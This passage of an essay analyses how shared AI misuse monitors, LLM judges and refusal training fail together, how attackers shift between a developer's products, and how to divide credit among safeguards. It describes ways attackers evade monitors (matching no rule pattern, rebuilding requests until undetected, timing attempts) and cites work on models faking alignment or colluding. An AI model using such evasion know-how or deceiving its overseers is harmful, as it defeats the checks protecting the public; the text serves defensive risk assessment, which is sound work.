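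Both methods become more complicated if a miss at the first layer already does some damage. In Alijagic's most extreme case, a failure of the first layer alone causes 99% of the loss. The two layers can then reduce the risk by only about half as much as the controller would otherwise allow, because little loss remains for the second layer to prevent. A second check on an agent's work has the same limitation if the first product has already revealed most of the dangerous information.

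### Layers that only look separate

Since a second pass through the same monitor adds so little, a developer might use a different classifier for the second check, or ask a language model to judge the exchange. The new check would have its own weights and its own name in the fault tree, but it could still share a base model, training data or a written policy with the first.

Software engineers had similar hopes for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote on the answers. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs written separately to one specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and attributes this to people with similar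 training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

#### Why separate versions fail together

A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in which versions fail together even though nobody copies anyone else's work and nothing breaks. In the model, each input has some chance of making a version fail, and some inputs are hard for every version. Two versions fail independently on any one input, but across all inputs their failures cluster on the hard ones.

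Take two separately built classifiers as an illustration. Each misses 1% of attempts that are easy to recognise, which make up 90% of the total, and 50% of the hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Each then has an average miss probability of 0.059. Independence would put the chance that both miss at 0.059², or 0.0035. The actual chance is:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

This is about seven times as high, even though the checks share no code, data or staff. The excess equals the variance of the difficulty, by the same identity that applies to an uncertain miss probability. Ghanem uses a more general version for two different checks, in which the chance that both miss is the product of their average miss probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both.

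The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that versions built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than independent ones. If the second classifier in the illustration did poorly on a different 10% of attempts, each classifier would usually catch the attempts the other handled poorly. Only 0.1% of attempts would get past both, less than a third of the rate expected under independence.

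#### What separate checks can share

Ghanem, writing about AI models that write, defend and attack software, argues that the same inputs are more likely to be hard for models with a common origin. Two models may share public training text, a base model or safety training, and they may run in the same software with the same instructions. Buying the second model from another company removes only some of these links, since both companies probably trained on much of the same public data.

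There is some evidence for this. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and all the models made broadly the same errors. He also reports that two 2026 preprints repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found substantial common failure. He acknowledges that his larger claim, that models fail together across writing, defending and testing, is still a hypothesis.

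He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio of 1 means independence, and anything higher means the checks fail together more often than independent checks would. For two passes through the monitor, the ratio is 0.0504 ÷ 0.0048, or about 10.6. To estimate it for two different checks, a developer has to run both on the same attempts and record the results of each attempt, not just each check's average.

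A shared policy also limits how much the classifiers can reduce risk. If the written rules leave out 3% of serious attempts, and every classifier learns from those rules, no number of classifiers will reduce the risk by more than a factor of about 33. In a fault tree, the gap in the policy should appear as a single event that contributes to every classifier's failure.

#### The model's own training as a layer

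A model's refusals are often the first safeguard in a scenario, before any monitor. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the methods that make models safe fail under the same conditions. They note that if ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure, the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

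The paper compares seven techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from people's ratings of answers, learning from an AI's ratings, and letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three may fail under five of the conditions, for instance if a model learns early on to pretend to share its developers' goals, if later training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave more widely, or if judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it. A sixth condition, collusion between AI systems, could also undermine the two that use AI feedback or supervision.

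Other pairs overlap less. Debate trains models to argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering changes the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, the only condition that threatens both is that a model may generalise dangerously from its safety training. That makes the pair attractive, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

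Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of reasoned judgements, some of which are inconsistent. For example, their summary table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis is useful for finding events that belong under several branches of a fault tree, but it can't supply their probabilities.

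An assessor can sometimes combine the miss probabilities of refusals and classifiers without assuming that the two fail independently. For example, the miss probability of about 0.05 for Anthropic's first classifiers applies to attacks that the model had failed to refuse, so it already includes any blind spots the two shared in that test. The assessor can therefore multiply it by the model's own miss probability of 0.86.

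### How often different checks miss the same action

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses directly for five checks on AI agents. The October 2026 preprint covers 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them labeled "block". The checks are a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns and four language models acting as judges, three of them from one company. Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it, or refer it to a person.

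Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. Both missed 29 of them (5.2%), compared with about 1.1% if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Adding the second judge to the first doubled the risk reduction factor, from 9.5 to 19, while adding the rules instead raised it to 80.

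#### Counting equivalent layers

To compare combinations, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the individual rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two independent layers score 2, while two equally accurate layers that always miss the same actions score 1.

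| Combination | Individual miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes in the running example | 6.9%, 6.9% | 0.48% | 5.0% | 1.12 |
| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

By this measure, a second language-model judge adds about a third of a layer, and a second pass through the shared monitor adds about an eighth. When Yang counted referrals to a person as misses, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. Using a judge from another company, DeepSeek, didn't help much either. Counted the same way, each pairing of it with one of the original four was worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

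The score is harder to interpret when one layer is much worse than the other, because its minimum is then above 1. The minimum occurs when the worse layer misses everything the better layer misses. For a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions, the minimum was more than 1.8, so a score near 2 gives almost no information about independence. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each score.

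#### Accuracy alone is a poor guide

A check can become more accurate without making the whole system safer. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any three of the judges had all missed. An assessor who looked only at the rule layer's miss rate would have wrongly credited the whole system with an improvement.

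A monitoring layer needs a low miss rate as well as independent errors. The original rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions involving cloud services and software supply chains, which they weren't written to cover. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if their errors are unrelated.

The rules might still reduce risk more than a second pass through the shared monitor. If the rules' misses were independent of the monitor's, even a 52.9% miss rate for the rules would give a joint miss probability of 0.036 and a risk reduction factor of 27. With the 13.4% miss rate from the full set of dangerous actions, the factor would be about 108. Two passes through the monitor give a factor of 19.8.

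How referrals are counted can also change the results. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. It missed 1.4% if those referrals count as catches but 9.8% if they count as misses, and the choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The right number depends on whether somebody reads the referrals in time. If a review team can read only 42% of its queue, the true figure would be closer to 9.8%.

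#### Limits of the measurements

Yang didn't establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The seven joint misses are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, and no pairing of the rules with a judge passed the main independence test, which Yang set before recollecting most of the data. The difference between the two kinds of pair is better supported, since it reappeared when Yang repeated the measurements with fixed versions of three judges.

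The actions and the rules come from the same project, and Yang is the sole author of the preprint and of the two earlier reports on that project. Results were less encouraging on 558 risky shell commands from another team's collection. Every check missed most of the cases, and the pairs of rules and judge were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

The data don't establish why the judges fail together. Actions that were also hard for the other checks explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, but the rest of the excess doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw, because the measure of difficulty may be incomplete.

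In 50 of one judge's 112 batches, the model version that answered was different from the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those, only the record of each call revealed the difference. A developer that measures two checks together also needs a record of each call, or it may measure a pair of checks it didn't intend to test.

Finally, nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checks. Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), whose work Yang discusses, tested seven defences built around a single model against an attacker who adapted. The defences' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that they could measure. Someone who knows the rules' text patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The rules then miss every time, and the factor of 108 falls to the 14.5 that the monitor achieves alone.

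## Attackers who move between deployments

The risk reductions for the three deployments can be added together only if the attempts against them are separate. An attacker who tries the chat app, then the API, then the coding agent is pursuing the same harm each time, so a monitor that blocks all three attempts has prevented at most one attack.

### Counting attackers instead of blocks

Suppose ten attackers each try all three products and the monitor blocks every attempt. The log contains thirty blocks, but the monitor has prevented no more than ten attacks. The true number may be lower, because some of the ten might have failed anyway and others may get what they want from another company's model.

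The nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combine four separate quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. When a blocked attacker tries another product, the number of attempts per attacker rises but the number of attackers stays the same.

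The distinction affects how much credit the monitor gets. Suppose each of the ten attackers tries the three products in turn within one year and stops after one success, which causes one unit of harm. Each attacker then has a 0.106 chance of succeeding, the same as the chance of harm in at least one deployment in the running example, so the expected harm from all ten is 1.06 units.

| | Counting 30 attempts | Counting 10 attackers |
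|---|---|---|
| Harm without the monitor | 30 | 10 |
| Harm with the monitor | 2.07 | 1.06 |
| Harm prevented | 27.9 | 8.9 |
| Risk reduction factor | 14.5 | 9.4 |

Counting attackers rather than attempts is correct only if a second success by the same attacker adds no harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs them only once, but an extortionist can do new damage with each success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. For attackers like these, an assessor should count every attempt that could harm a new victim.

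Both counts are hard to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts gave Murray and colleagues figures for one of the models. They disagreed much more about how much AI raises the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the probability of success, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

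### Displacement from one product to another

Displacement occurs when an attacker who is blocked in one deployment moves to another. In a separate example with the same monitor, 100 attackers each try the chat app (A) first. Of those the monitor blocks, 80% move to the API (B) and the rest give up. Nobody tries more than twice, either product would serve the attacker's purpose, and all 100 would succeed without the monitor.

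If the monitor screens only the chat app, it blocks 93.1 attempts on average. Of the blocked attackers, 74.5 move to the API and succeed there, because nothing screens it. Total harm falls only from 100 to 81.4, a reduction of 18.6, which is about a fifth of what an assessor who looked only at the chat app would claim.

If the monitor screens both products, it blocks 98 attempts at the chat app in a normal year. Of the blocked attackers, 78.4 move to the API, where 2% of them (1.57) succeed. In a bad year, all 100 succeed at the chat app, so nobody needs to move. Averaged over all years, about 1.5 attackers succeed at the API and 6.9 at the chat app, so the net reduction is 91.6 successful attacks.

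| Where the monitor runs | Blocks | Successes at the chat app | Successes at the API | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app only | 93.1 | 6.9 | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| API only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 166.1 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 91.6 |

Monitoring the API alone prevents no harms here, because every attacker starts at the chat app and succeeds there. If the monitor already screens the chat app, extending it to the API prevents another 73 harms. The API's contribution therefore depends on whether the chat app is also monitored, so dividing the 91.6 prevented harms between the two products requires a separate rule.

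An attacker's second try has the 2% miss probability of a normal year, because attackers move on only after the monitor blocks them, and a block shows that the monitor is working that year. This assumes that a common-cause failure lasts all year and affects both products. An assessor could easily use the average of 0.069 by mistake, which would give 5.1 successes at the API instead of 1.5.

If the API had its own independent monitor of equal quality, a block at the chat app would not be evidence that the API's monitor was working. The figure of 5.1 would then be correct, and the net reduction would be 88.0. Sharing the monitor is slightly better in this case because each attacker needs only one success.

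The same calculation works for other figures:

net reduction = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share who move × chance that the second try succeeds)

A developer will seldom know what share of attackers move between deployments. If the monitor screens only the chat app, the net reduction could be anywhere from zero, if all attackers move, to 93.1, if none do. If it screens both products, the range is only 91.2 to 93.1. A single unscreened route, such as the feedback platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers stayed off, can cancel most of the protection elsewhere if attackers find it.

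### Changed and unchanged retries

The figure of 91.6 assumes that each retry has an independent 2% chance of being missed while the monitor works. An attacker who sends the same text to the same classifier will probably get the same result, unless the API gives the classifier different surrounding text. Changing the request may raise the chance of a miss above 2%, especially if the first block revealed something useful.

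| Chance that a retry succeeds while the monitor works | Successes at the API | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the classifier repeats its decision) | 0 | 93.1 |
| 2% (a fresh chance) | 1.5 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 85.7 |
| 50% | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| 100% | 74.5 | 18.6 |

A weakness that someone finds in a shared monitor through one deployment can apply to every deployment that uses it. If attackers always succeed when they change a blocked request and try again, screening the API does not reduce risk.

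Changing an attack may take little effort. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until none did. Those products do not monitor AI models, but the case is a reason not to assume that attackers repeat a failed attempt unchanged.

Attackers may also try more than twice. If 80% of blocked attackers try again after each block, with an independent 2% chance of success each time, then 13.8 of the 100 eventually succeed and the net reduction is 86.2. The log would contain about 431 blocks, five times the number of harms prevented. A developer that measured success by counting blocks would therefore seem to do better when its attackers were more persistent.

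### Bans and detections that protect other products

A detection in one product can also protect the others. Suppose the developer bans some of the people it catches in the chat app from all its products, and this stops half of those who would otherwise have moved to the API. If the monitor screens only the chat app, successes at the API fall from 74.5 to 37.2, and the net reduction rises from 18.6 to 55.9. If the monitor screens both, the net reduction rises only from 91.6 to 92.4. Banning people from every product therefore helps most when some products lack screening.

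Such a ban works only if the products share account records and the developer acts before the attacker moves. If review takes a day and the attacker switches within minutes, the ban comes too late. An attacker may also use someone else's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen API key against further organisations for about three weeks. Banning the attacker's own account wouldn't have prevented that.

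Bans that follow detections in the chat app can keep the number of attempts at the API low, so the API's assessor may wrongly conclude that the API needs little protection. The chat app's assessor can claim credit for preventing harms at the API through these bans, but then the API's assessor can't claim the same credit.

Detection can help even without a ban. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each operation it disrupted to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If a developer uses such lessons to improve a shared classifier, every deployment that relies on the classifier gets the improvement at the next update. A warning to another company may also protect products that the developer doesn't run.

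### Absolute and marginal risk

Blocked attackers can also move to a different company's model. Suppose the second product in the displacement example is a rival's unscreened model that would work equally well for the attackers. Suppose also that if the developer had never offered its product, 80 of the 100 attackers would have gone straight to the rival and the other 20 would have given up.

| Harm | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Reduction |
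|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's product | 100 | 6.9 | 93.1 |
| Through either company's product | 100 | 81.4 | 18.6 |
| Added by the developer to the 80 that would occur anyway | 20 | 1.4 | 18.6 |

The developer's absolute risk, meaning the harm that comes through its own product, is 6.9. Its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds given what others offer, is 1.4. The monitor reduces absolute risk by 93.1 units but marginal risk by only 18.6. Reporting 93.1 as the benefit to the world would ignore the 74.5 attackers who succeed elsewhere.

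In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic defines marginal risk similarly, as the risk its systems add beyond the risk from other developers' systems. But it uses "absolute" for the risk across the whole industry if all developers had models and practices like its own. In the example, the rival would then have an independent monitor of equal quality, and total harm would be 12.0. Anyone comparing two developers' claims about absolute risk therefore has to check which developers' harm each figure includes.

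OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company's Safety Advisory Group considers when it decides whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient: the model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and "baseline risk from other deployments". The last item covers other companies' models that have reached dangerous levels of capability, and the public evidence about their safeguards. No item specifically covers people who move between OpenAI's own products, although the company expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those it already has.

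OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. In the example, dropping the monitor because the rival has none would raise total harm from 81.4 to 100. The developer could meet the condition on overall risk only by judging that this increase isn't meaningful.

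Marginal risk has a further drawback as a standard, because each company that weakens its safeguards makes it look less harmful for the next one to do the same. The developer's monitor prevents 88.0 units of harm while the rival has a monitor, but only 18.6 once the rival drops its own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead to a collective weakening of standards.

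A fixed baseline avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers fixed historical standards clearer and more consistent, but notes that they could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. OpenAI uses both approaches. It sets its threshold for high biological and chemical capability by comparing the model's help with tools available in 2021, while its rule on marginal risk depends on what rivals do now. These rules may change, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework.

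It seems best to report absolute risk first, because a developer can estimate it from its own products. Marginal risk also depends on rivals' safeguards and on where blocked attackers go, which the developer knows less about.

### The dispute over probabilities for intelligent opponents

These examples treat attackers' behaviour as a set of fixed percentages, and terrorism analysts have argued for years over whether that is legitimate. Several methods for protecting American infrastructure multiply threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the resulting harm). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such methods can fail to direct resources where they would reduce risk most. A developer that multiplies attempts per year, miss probability and harm per miss uses nearly the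 same formula.

Ezell and colleagues defended PRA for terrorism in 2010. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk and argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist, an earthquake or a machine, depends on what the analyst knows. On this view, an analyst who is unsure what attackers will do can still express that uncertainty as a probability. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gave the general approach some support. It called the treatment of risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework". That function needn't be a simple product, so one can accept the framework and still object to multiplying the three terms.

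Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may include the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem too unlikely to work. The two attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rank first, any ranking will prove correct.

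Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between two ports. An attack on the easier one has a 60% chance of success, and an attack on the harder one 30%. A successful attack kills a million people if the port is undefended. The defender can cut that loss by 900,000 at one port or by 800,000 at each. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on the easier port, so the defender puts all the defences there, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on the easier port would succeed, there is a 40% chance that they learn it would fail and go to the harder port instead. Concentrating the defences still saves 540,000 lives on average, but dividing them now saves 576,000.

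The displacement example has the same weakness. The net reduction of 18.6 from screening the chat app alone depends on attackers starting there. Publishing the estimate could make it false, because attackers who learn that the API is unscreened can all start at the API, and the monitor then prevents nothing.

Attackers can also choose when to act. If they can partly tell when the monitor has failed, and make attempts five times as often in bad years as in normal ones, its average miss probability rises from 0.069 to 0.224 and its risk reduction factor falls from 14.5 to 4.5, without any change in the monitor. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the ordinary average miss probability would leave out this effect, because attempts are more frequent when the miss probability is higher.

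For these cases, Brown and Cox recommend setting out the range of probabilities that attackers' knowledge could produce, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. If only the chat app has the monitor, the worst case is no protection. If both products have it, the net reduction is at least 91.2 wherever attackers start, provided that they try each product no more than once and a retry's chance of success stays at 2%. The developer can therefore choose between the two arrangements without knowing where attackers will start or how many will move. Alternatively, the defender can use a model to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox and colleagues calling such models a practical alternative. To use them, the defender still has to know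 what the attacker wants.

Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work for a full analysis of terrorism risk. That is a reasonable doubt about those methods, but one counterexample shows that attackers can't always be treated like earthquakes. For a shared monitor, the critics' objection to PRA applies most strongly to estimates of how many attacks will occur and where. It applies less to a conditional claim, such as how many of 100 specified attempts the monitor would block, though even that claim fails if real attackers use different methods.

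Better-informed attackers are not always more dangerous. In the two-port example, an attack is least likely when the attacker can research both targets, because 28% of the time neither attack would work and the attacker stays away. A developer that convincingly shows that all its products are protected may similarly discourage some people from trying, and its count of blocks will not include them.

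## Dividing the credit among safeguards and deployments

A shared monitor is rarely a deployment's only safeguard. Developers also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. When either safeguard alone would have stopped an attempt at misuse, the team that trained the model and the team that built the monitor can each claim credit for stopping it, so the developer needs a rule for dividing the credit.

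Suppose the running example also includes refusal training, which misses 20% of attempts in the chat app (A) and 50% in the API (B). The coding agent (C) has no refusal training. Each deployment still faces one attempt a year that would cause one unit of harm, and the monitor still misses 6.9% of attempts on average. The first calculations assume that the two safeguards miss attempts independently.

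### Three ways to credit two safeguards

In the chat app, harm occurs only if both safeguards miss, so the residual risk is 0.20 × 0.069 = 0.0138 units a year, and the two safeguards together prevent 0.986 units.

An assessor could credit each safeguard with its stand-alone effect, the harm it would prevent if it were the only one. The assessor could instead use the removal effect, the harm that would return if the developer removed that safeguard and kept the other. A third option is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a safeguard's added effect over all the orders in which the developer could have added the safeguards. With two safeguards there are two orders, so the Shapley value is halfway between the stand-alone effect and the removal effect.

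| Credit in the chat app | Refusal training | Monitor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone effect | 1 − 0.20 = 0.800 | 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 | 1.731 |
| Removal effect | 0.069 − 0.0138 = 0.055 | 0.20 − 0.0138 = 0.186 | 0.241 |
| Shapley value | (0.800 + 0.055) ÷ 2 = 0.428 | (0.931 + 0.186) ÷ 2 = 0.559 | 0.986 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the harm that the safeguards actually prevent (the last digit differs slightly because of rounding). Sorting the attempts by which safeguard would stop them explains why:

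| Who would stop the attempt | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Only refusal training | 0.80 × 0.069 = 0.055 |
| Only the monitor | 0.20 × 0.931 = 0.186 |
| Either one | 0.80 × 0.931 = 0.745 |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.069 = 0.014 |

Adding the stand-alone effects counts the 0.745 twice, while adding the removal effects leaves it out. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each safeguard.

The small removal effect of refusal training is an average over years with and without a common-cause failure of the monitor. Removing refusal training from the chat app would add 0.016 units of harm in a normal year and 0.8 in a year with such a failure. Nearly three quarters of the average comes from the failure years, when refusal training is the only safeguard still working.

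### Adding the credit across deployments

The same calculation for the API gives refusal training a credit of (0.500 + 0.0345) ÷ 2 = 0.267 and the monitor a credit of (0.931 + 0.4655) ÷ 2 = 0.698. In the coding agent, the monitor is the only safeguard, so it gets the full 0.931.

| Shapley credit | Chat app | API | Coding agent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.428 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.695 |
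| Monitor | 0.559 | 0.698 | 0.931 | 2.188 |
| Harm prevented | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.931 | 2.883 |

The developer would get the same 0.695 and 2.188 by calculating Shapley values once for all three products together. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists this as one of four properties that, taken together, only the Shapley value has:

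- Efficiency: the credits add up to what all the contributors achieve together.
- Symmetry: two contributors that add the same amount to every combination get the same credit.
- Dummy: a contributor that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one total is the sum of two others, each contributor's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

Additivity applies here because the developer's total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm in each product, even though the monitor can fail in all of them at once. Some other ways of dividing the total lack this property. For example, if an assessor divided the prevented harm in proportion to each safeguard's stand-alone effect, refusal training would get 0.456 in the chat app and 0.337 in the API, or 0.793 altogether. Applying the same rule to the developer's totals gives it 0.916, so the product teams and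 the head office would disagree about how much credit it gets.

The credits don't add across products if the developer measures the chance of at least one harm in a year. That chance is 8.2% with both safeguards, 10.6% with the monitor alone, and 100% with refusal training alone, which leaves the coding agent unprotected. The Shapley value of refusal training is then only 0.012 out of a total reduction of 0.918, whereas it gets about a quarter of the credit for reducing expected harm. An assessor who reports a safeguard's share of the credit therefore has to say which measure of risk they used.

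### Where the Shapley value misleads

Suppose instead that the safeguards in the chat app don't miss independently, and that everything the monitor misses also gets past refusal training. Refusal training still misses 20% of attempts and the monitor 6.9%, but the residual risk is now 0.069, the same as with the monitor alone, so removing refusal training wouldn't change the risk. Yet its Shapley value is (0.80 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.40, because it stops 80% of attempts when it is added first and no additional attempts when it is added second.

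The dummy property doesn't prevent this, since refusal training would be useful without the monitor. The 0.40 may be a fair share of the credit for the prevented harm, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to keep paying for refusal training.

The credit also depends on how the assessor lists the safeguards. The monitor works only if the routing software sends traffic to the classifier. If an assessor lists the routing and the classifier as two contributors, there are six orders instead of two, and refusal training comes before the complete monitor in four of them. With independent misses, refusal training's credit in the chat app rises from 0.428 to 0.552, and the two parts of the monitor share the remaining 0.434, although the app's safety has not changed. A developer that wants to compare credits from year to year should therefore use the same list of safeguards each year.

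Improvements to other safeguards can also reduce a safeguard's credit. If the developer gave the coding agent refusal training as good as the chat app's, the monitor's total credit would fall from 2.188 to 1.815, even though the monitor had not changed. A manager who rewarded teams by their Shapley credit would then penalise the monitor's team because colleagues had improved the refusal training.

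### Credit for protecting each product

The same rule can divide credit between deployments when attackers move from one to another. In the earlier example of displacement from the chat app to the API, screening the chat app alone prevented 18.6 harms, screening the API alone prevented none, and screening both prevented 91.6. The contributors are now the decisions to screen each product:

- Chat app: (18.6 + 91.6) ÷ 2 = 55.1
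- API: (0 + 73.0) ÷ 2 = 36.5

In this example, screening both the chat app and the API gives a total risk reduction of 91.6, but the stand-alone effects add up to only 18.6. The remaining 73.0 comes from screening both at once, since attackers can get around screening on just one by using the other. The removal effects add up to 164.6, far more than the total, because removing either screen reopens that route. Refusal training and the monitor had the opposite pattern because each can prevent much of the harm that the other prevents.

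This division depends as much on how attackers behave as on the monitor. If half of them started at the API and the rest of the example stayed the same, each product would get a credit of 45.8. The API's credit is only 36.5, but the developer would lose 73.0 if it stopped screening the API.

### Importance measures in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear analysts usually want to know which failures deserve attention, rather than how to share out a total. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished between a plant feature's importance for reducing risk further and its importance for keeping risk at its present level. In *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, Vesely and Davis (1985) proposed using such measures to set priorities for upgrades, inspections and reliability programmes.

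Haugen and Rausand's slides, *Importance of Basic Events*, define the common importance measures. Each is based on how the probability of a fault tree's "top event", which is harm in this example, changes when the probability of one failure changes and the others stay fixed.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Risk if the failure is certain − risk if it is impossible | How strongly does risk respond to this failure's probability? |
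| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | Risk if the failure is certain ÷ present risk | How much worse would things be if this failed? |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | Present risk ÷ risk if the failure is impossible | How much better would things be if this never failed? |
| Fussell–Vesely | Chance that a minimal cut set containing the failure has occurred, given that harm has | How much of the present risk involves this failure? |

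*Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) inverts the ratio that defines the third measure, risk reduction worth, so readers have to check whether a high or a low value indicates greater importance in each source.

In the chat app, harm requires a miss by refusal training together with either a common-cause failure or an ordinary miss by the monitor. With independent probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, the measures are:

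| Failure | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | Fussell–Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training misses | 0.069 | 5.0 | Infinite | 1.00 |
| Common-cause failure | 0.196 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary miss by the monitor | 0.190 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

The common-cause failure and the ordinary miss have the same RAW because either one disables the monitor for that attempt. The common-cause failure has a higher RRW because it is more likely, so preventing it would help more. An assessor who looked only at RAW might spend as much on preventing the ordinary miss as on preventing the common-cause failure. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, note that analysts sometimes use two measures together, such as RAW and Fussell–Vesely.

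The Birnbaum measure of a failure doesn't depend on that failure's own probability. This makes it useful for deciding which estimates to improve, though Haugen and Rausand see it as a possible weakness. An analyst can start with rough figures and then focus on refining those for the failures with high Birnbaum values. In the chat app, an error of one percentage point in the chance of a common-cause failure shifts the estimated risk nearly three times as much as the same error in refusal training's miss probability.

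#### Why the values need not add up

The three Fussell–Vesely values add up to 2.01, although all of the risk would be only 1. The measure counts each harm in the chat app at least twice because every harm involves both a miss by refusal training and some failure of the monitor. Borgonovo notes that failures joined by the same AND gate all have the same Fussell–Vesely value, which is also the value for the group. The monitor as a whole has a value of 1, the same as refusal training.

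Birnbaum values don't add either. The two ways in which the monitor can fail have values of 0.196 and 0.190, which sum to 0.386. Making the whole monitor certain to fail, rather than certain to work, raises the risk from 0 to 0.20. The sum is nearly double that because once one failure has disabled the monitor, the other adds no further risk.

#### Measures for a monitor that several products share

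Ratios such as RAW can hide how much depends on a shared monitor. The common-cause failure has a RAW of 14.5 in the chat app, the API and the coding agent, both individually and combined. Its Birnbaum value is 0.196 in the chat app, 0.49 in the API and 0.98 in the coding agent. These add up to 1.67 units for the developer as a whole, 8.5 times what the chat app's assessor sees. They can be added because they concern one failure and three separate harms, but the Birnbaum values of different failures can't be.

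Setting one probability to 1 and leaving the others unchanged is also wrong when the failures depend on each other. Borgonovo cites Curtis Smith's advice that an analyst who assumes a component has failed should also adjust the probabilities of common-cause failure elsewhere in the model. In the running example, a miss by the monitor in the chat app raises the chance of a miss in the API that year from 6.9% to 73%.

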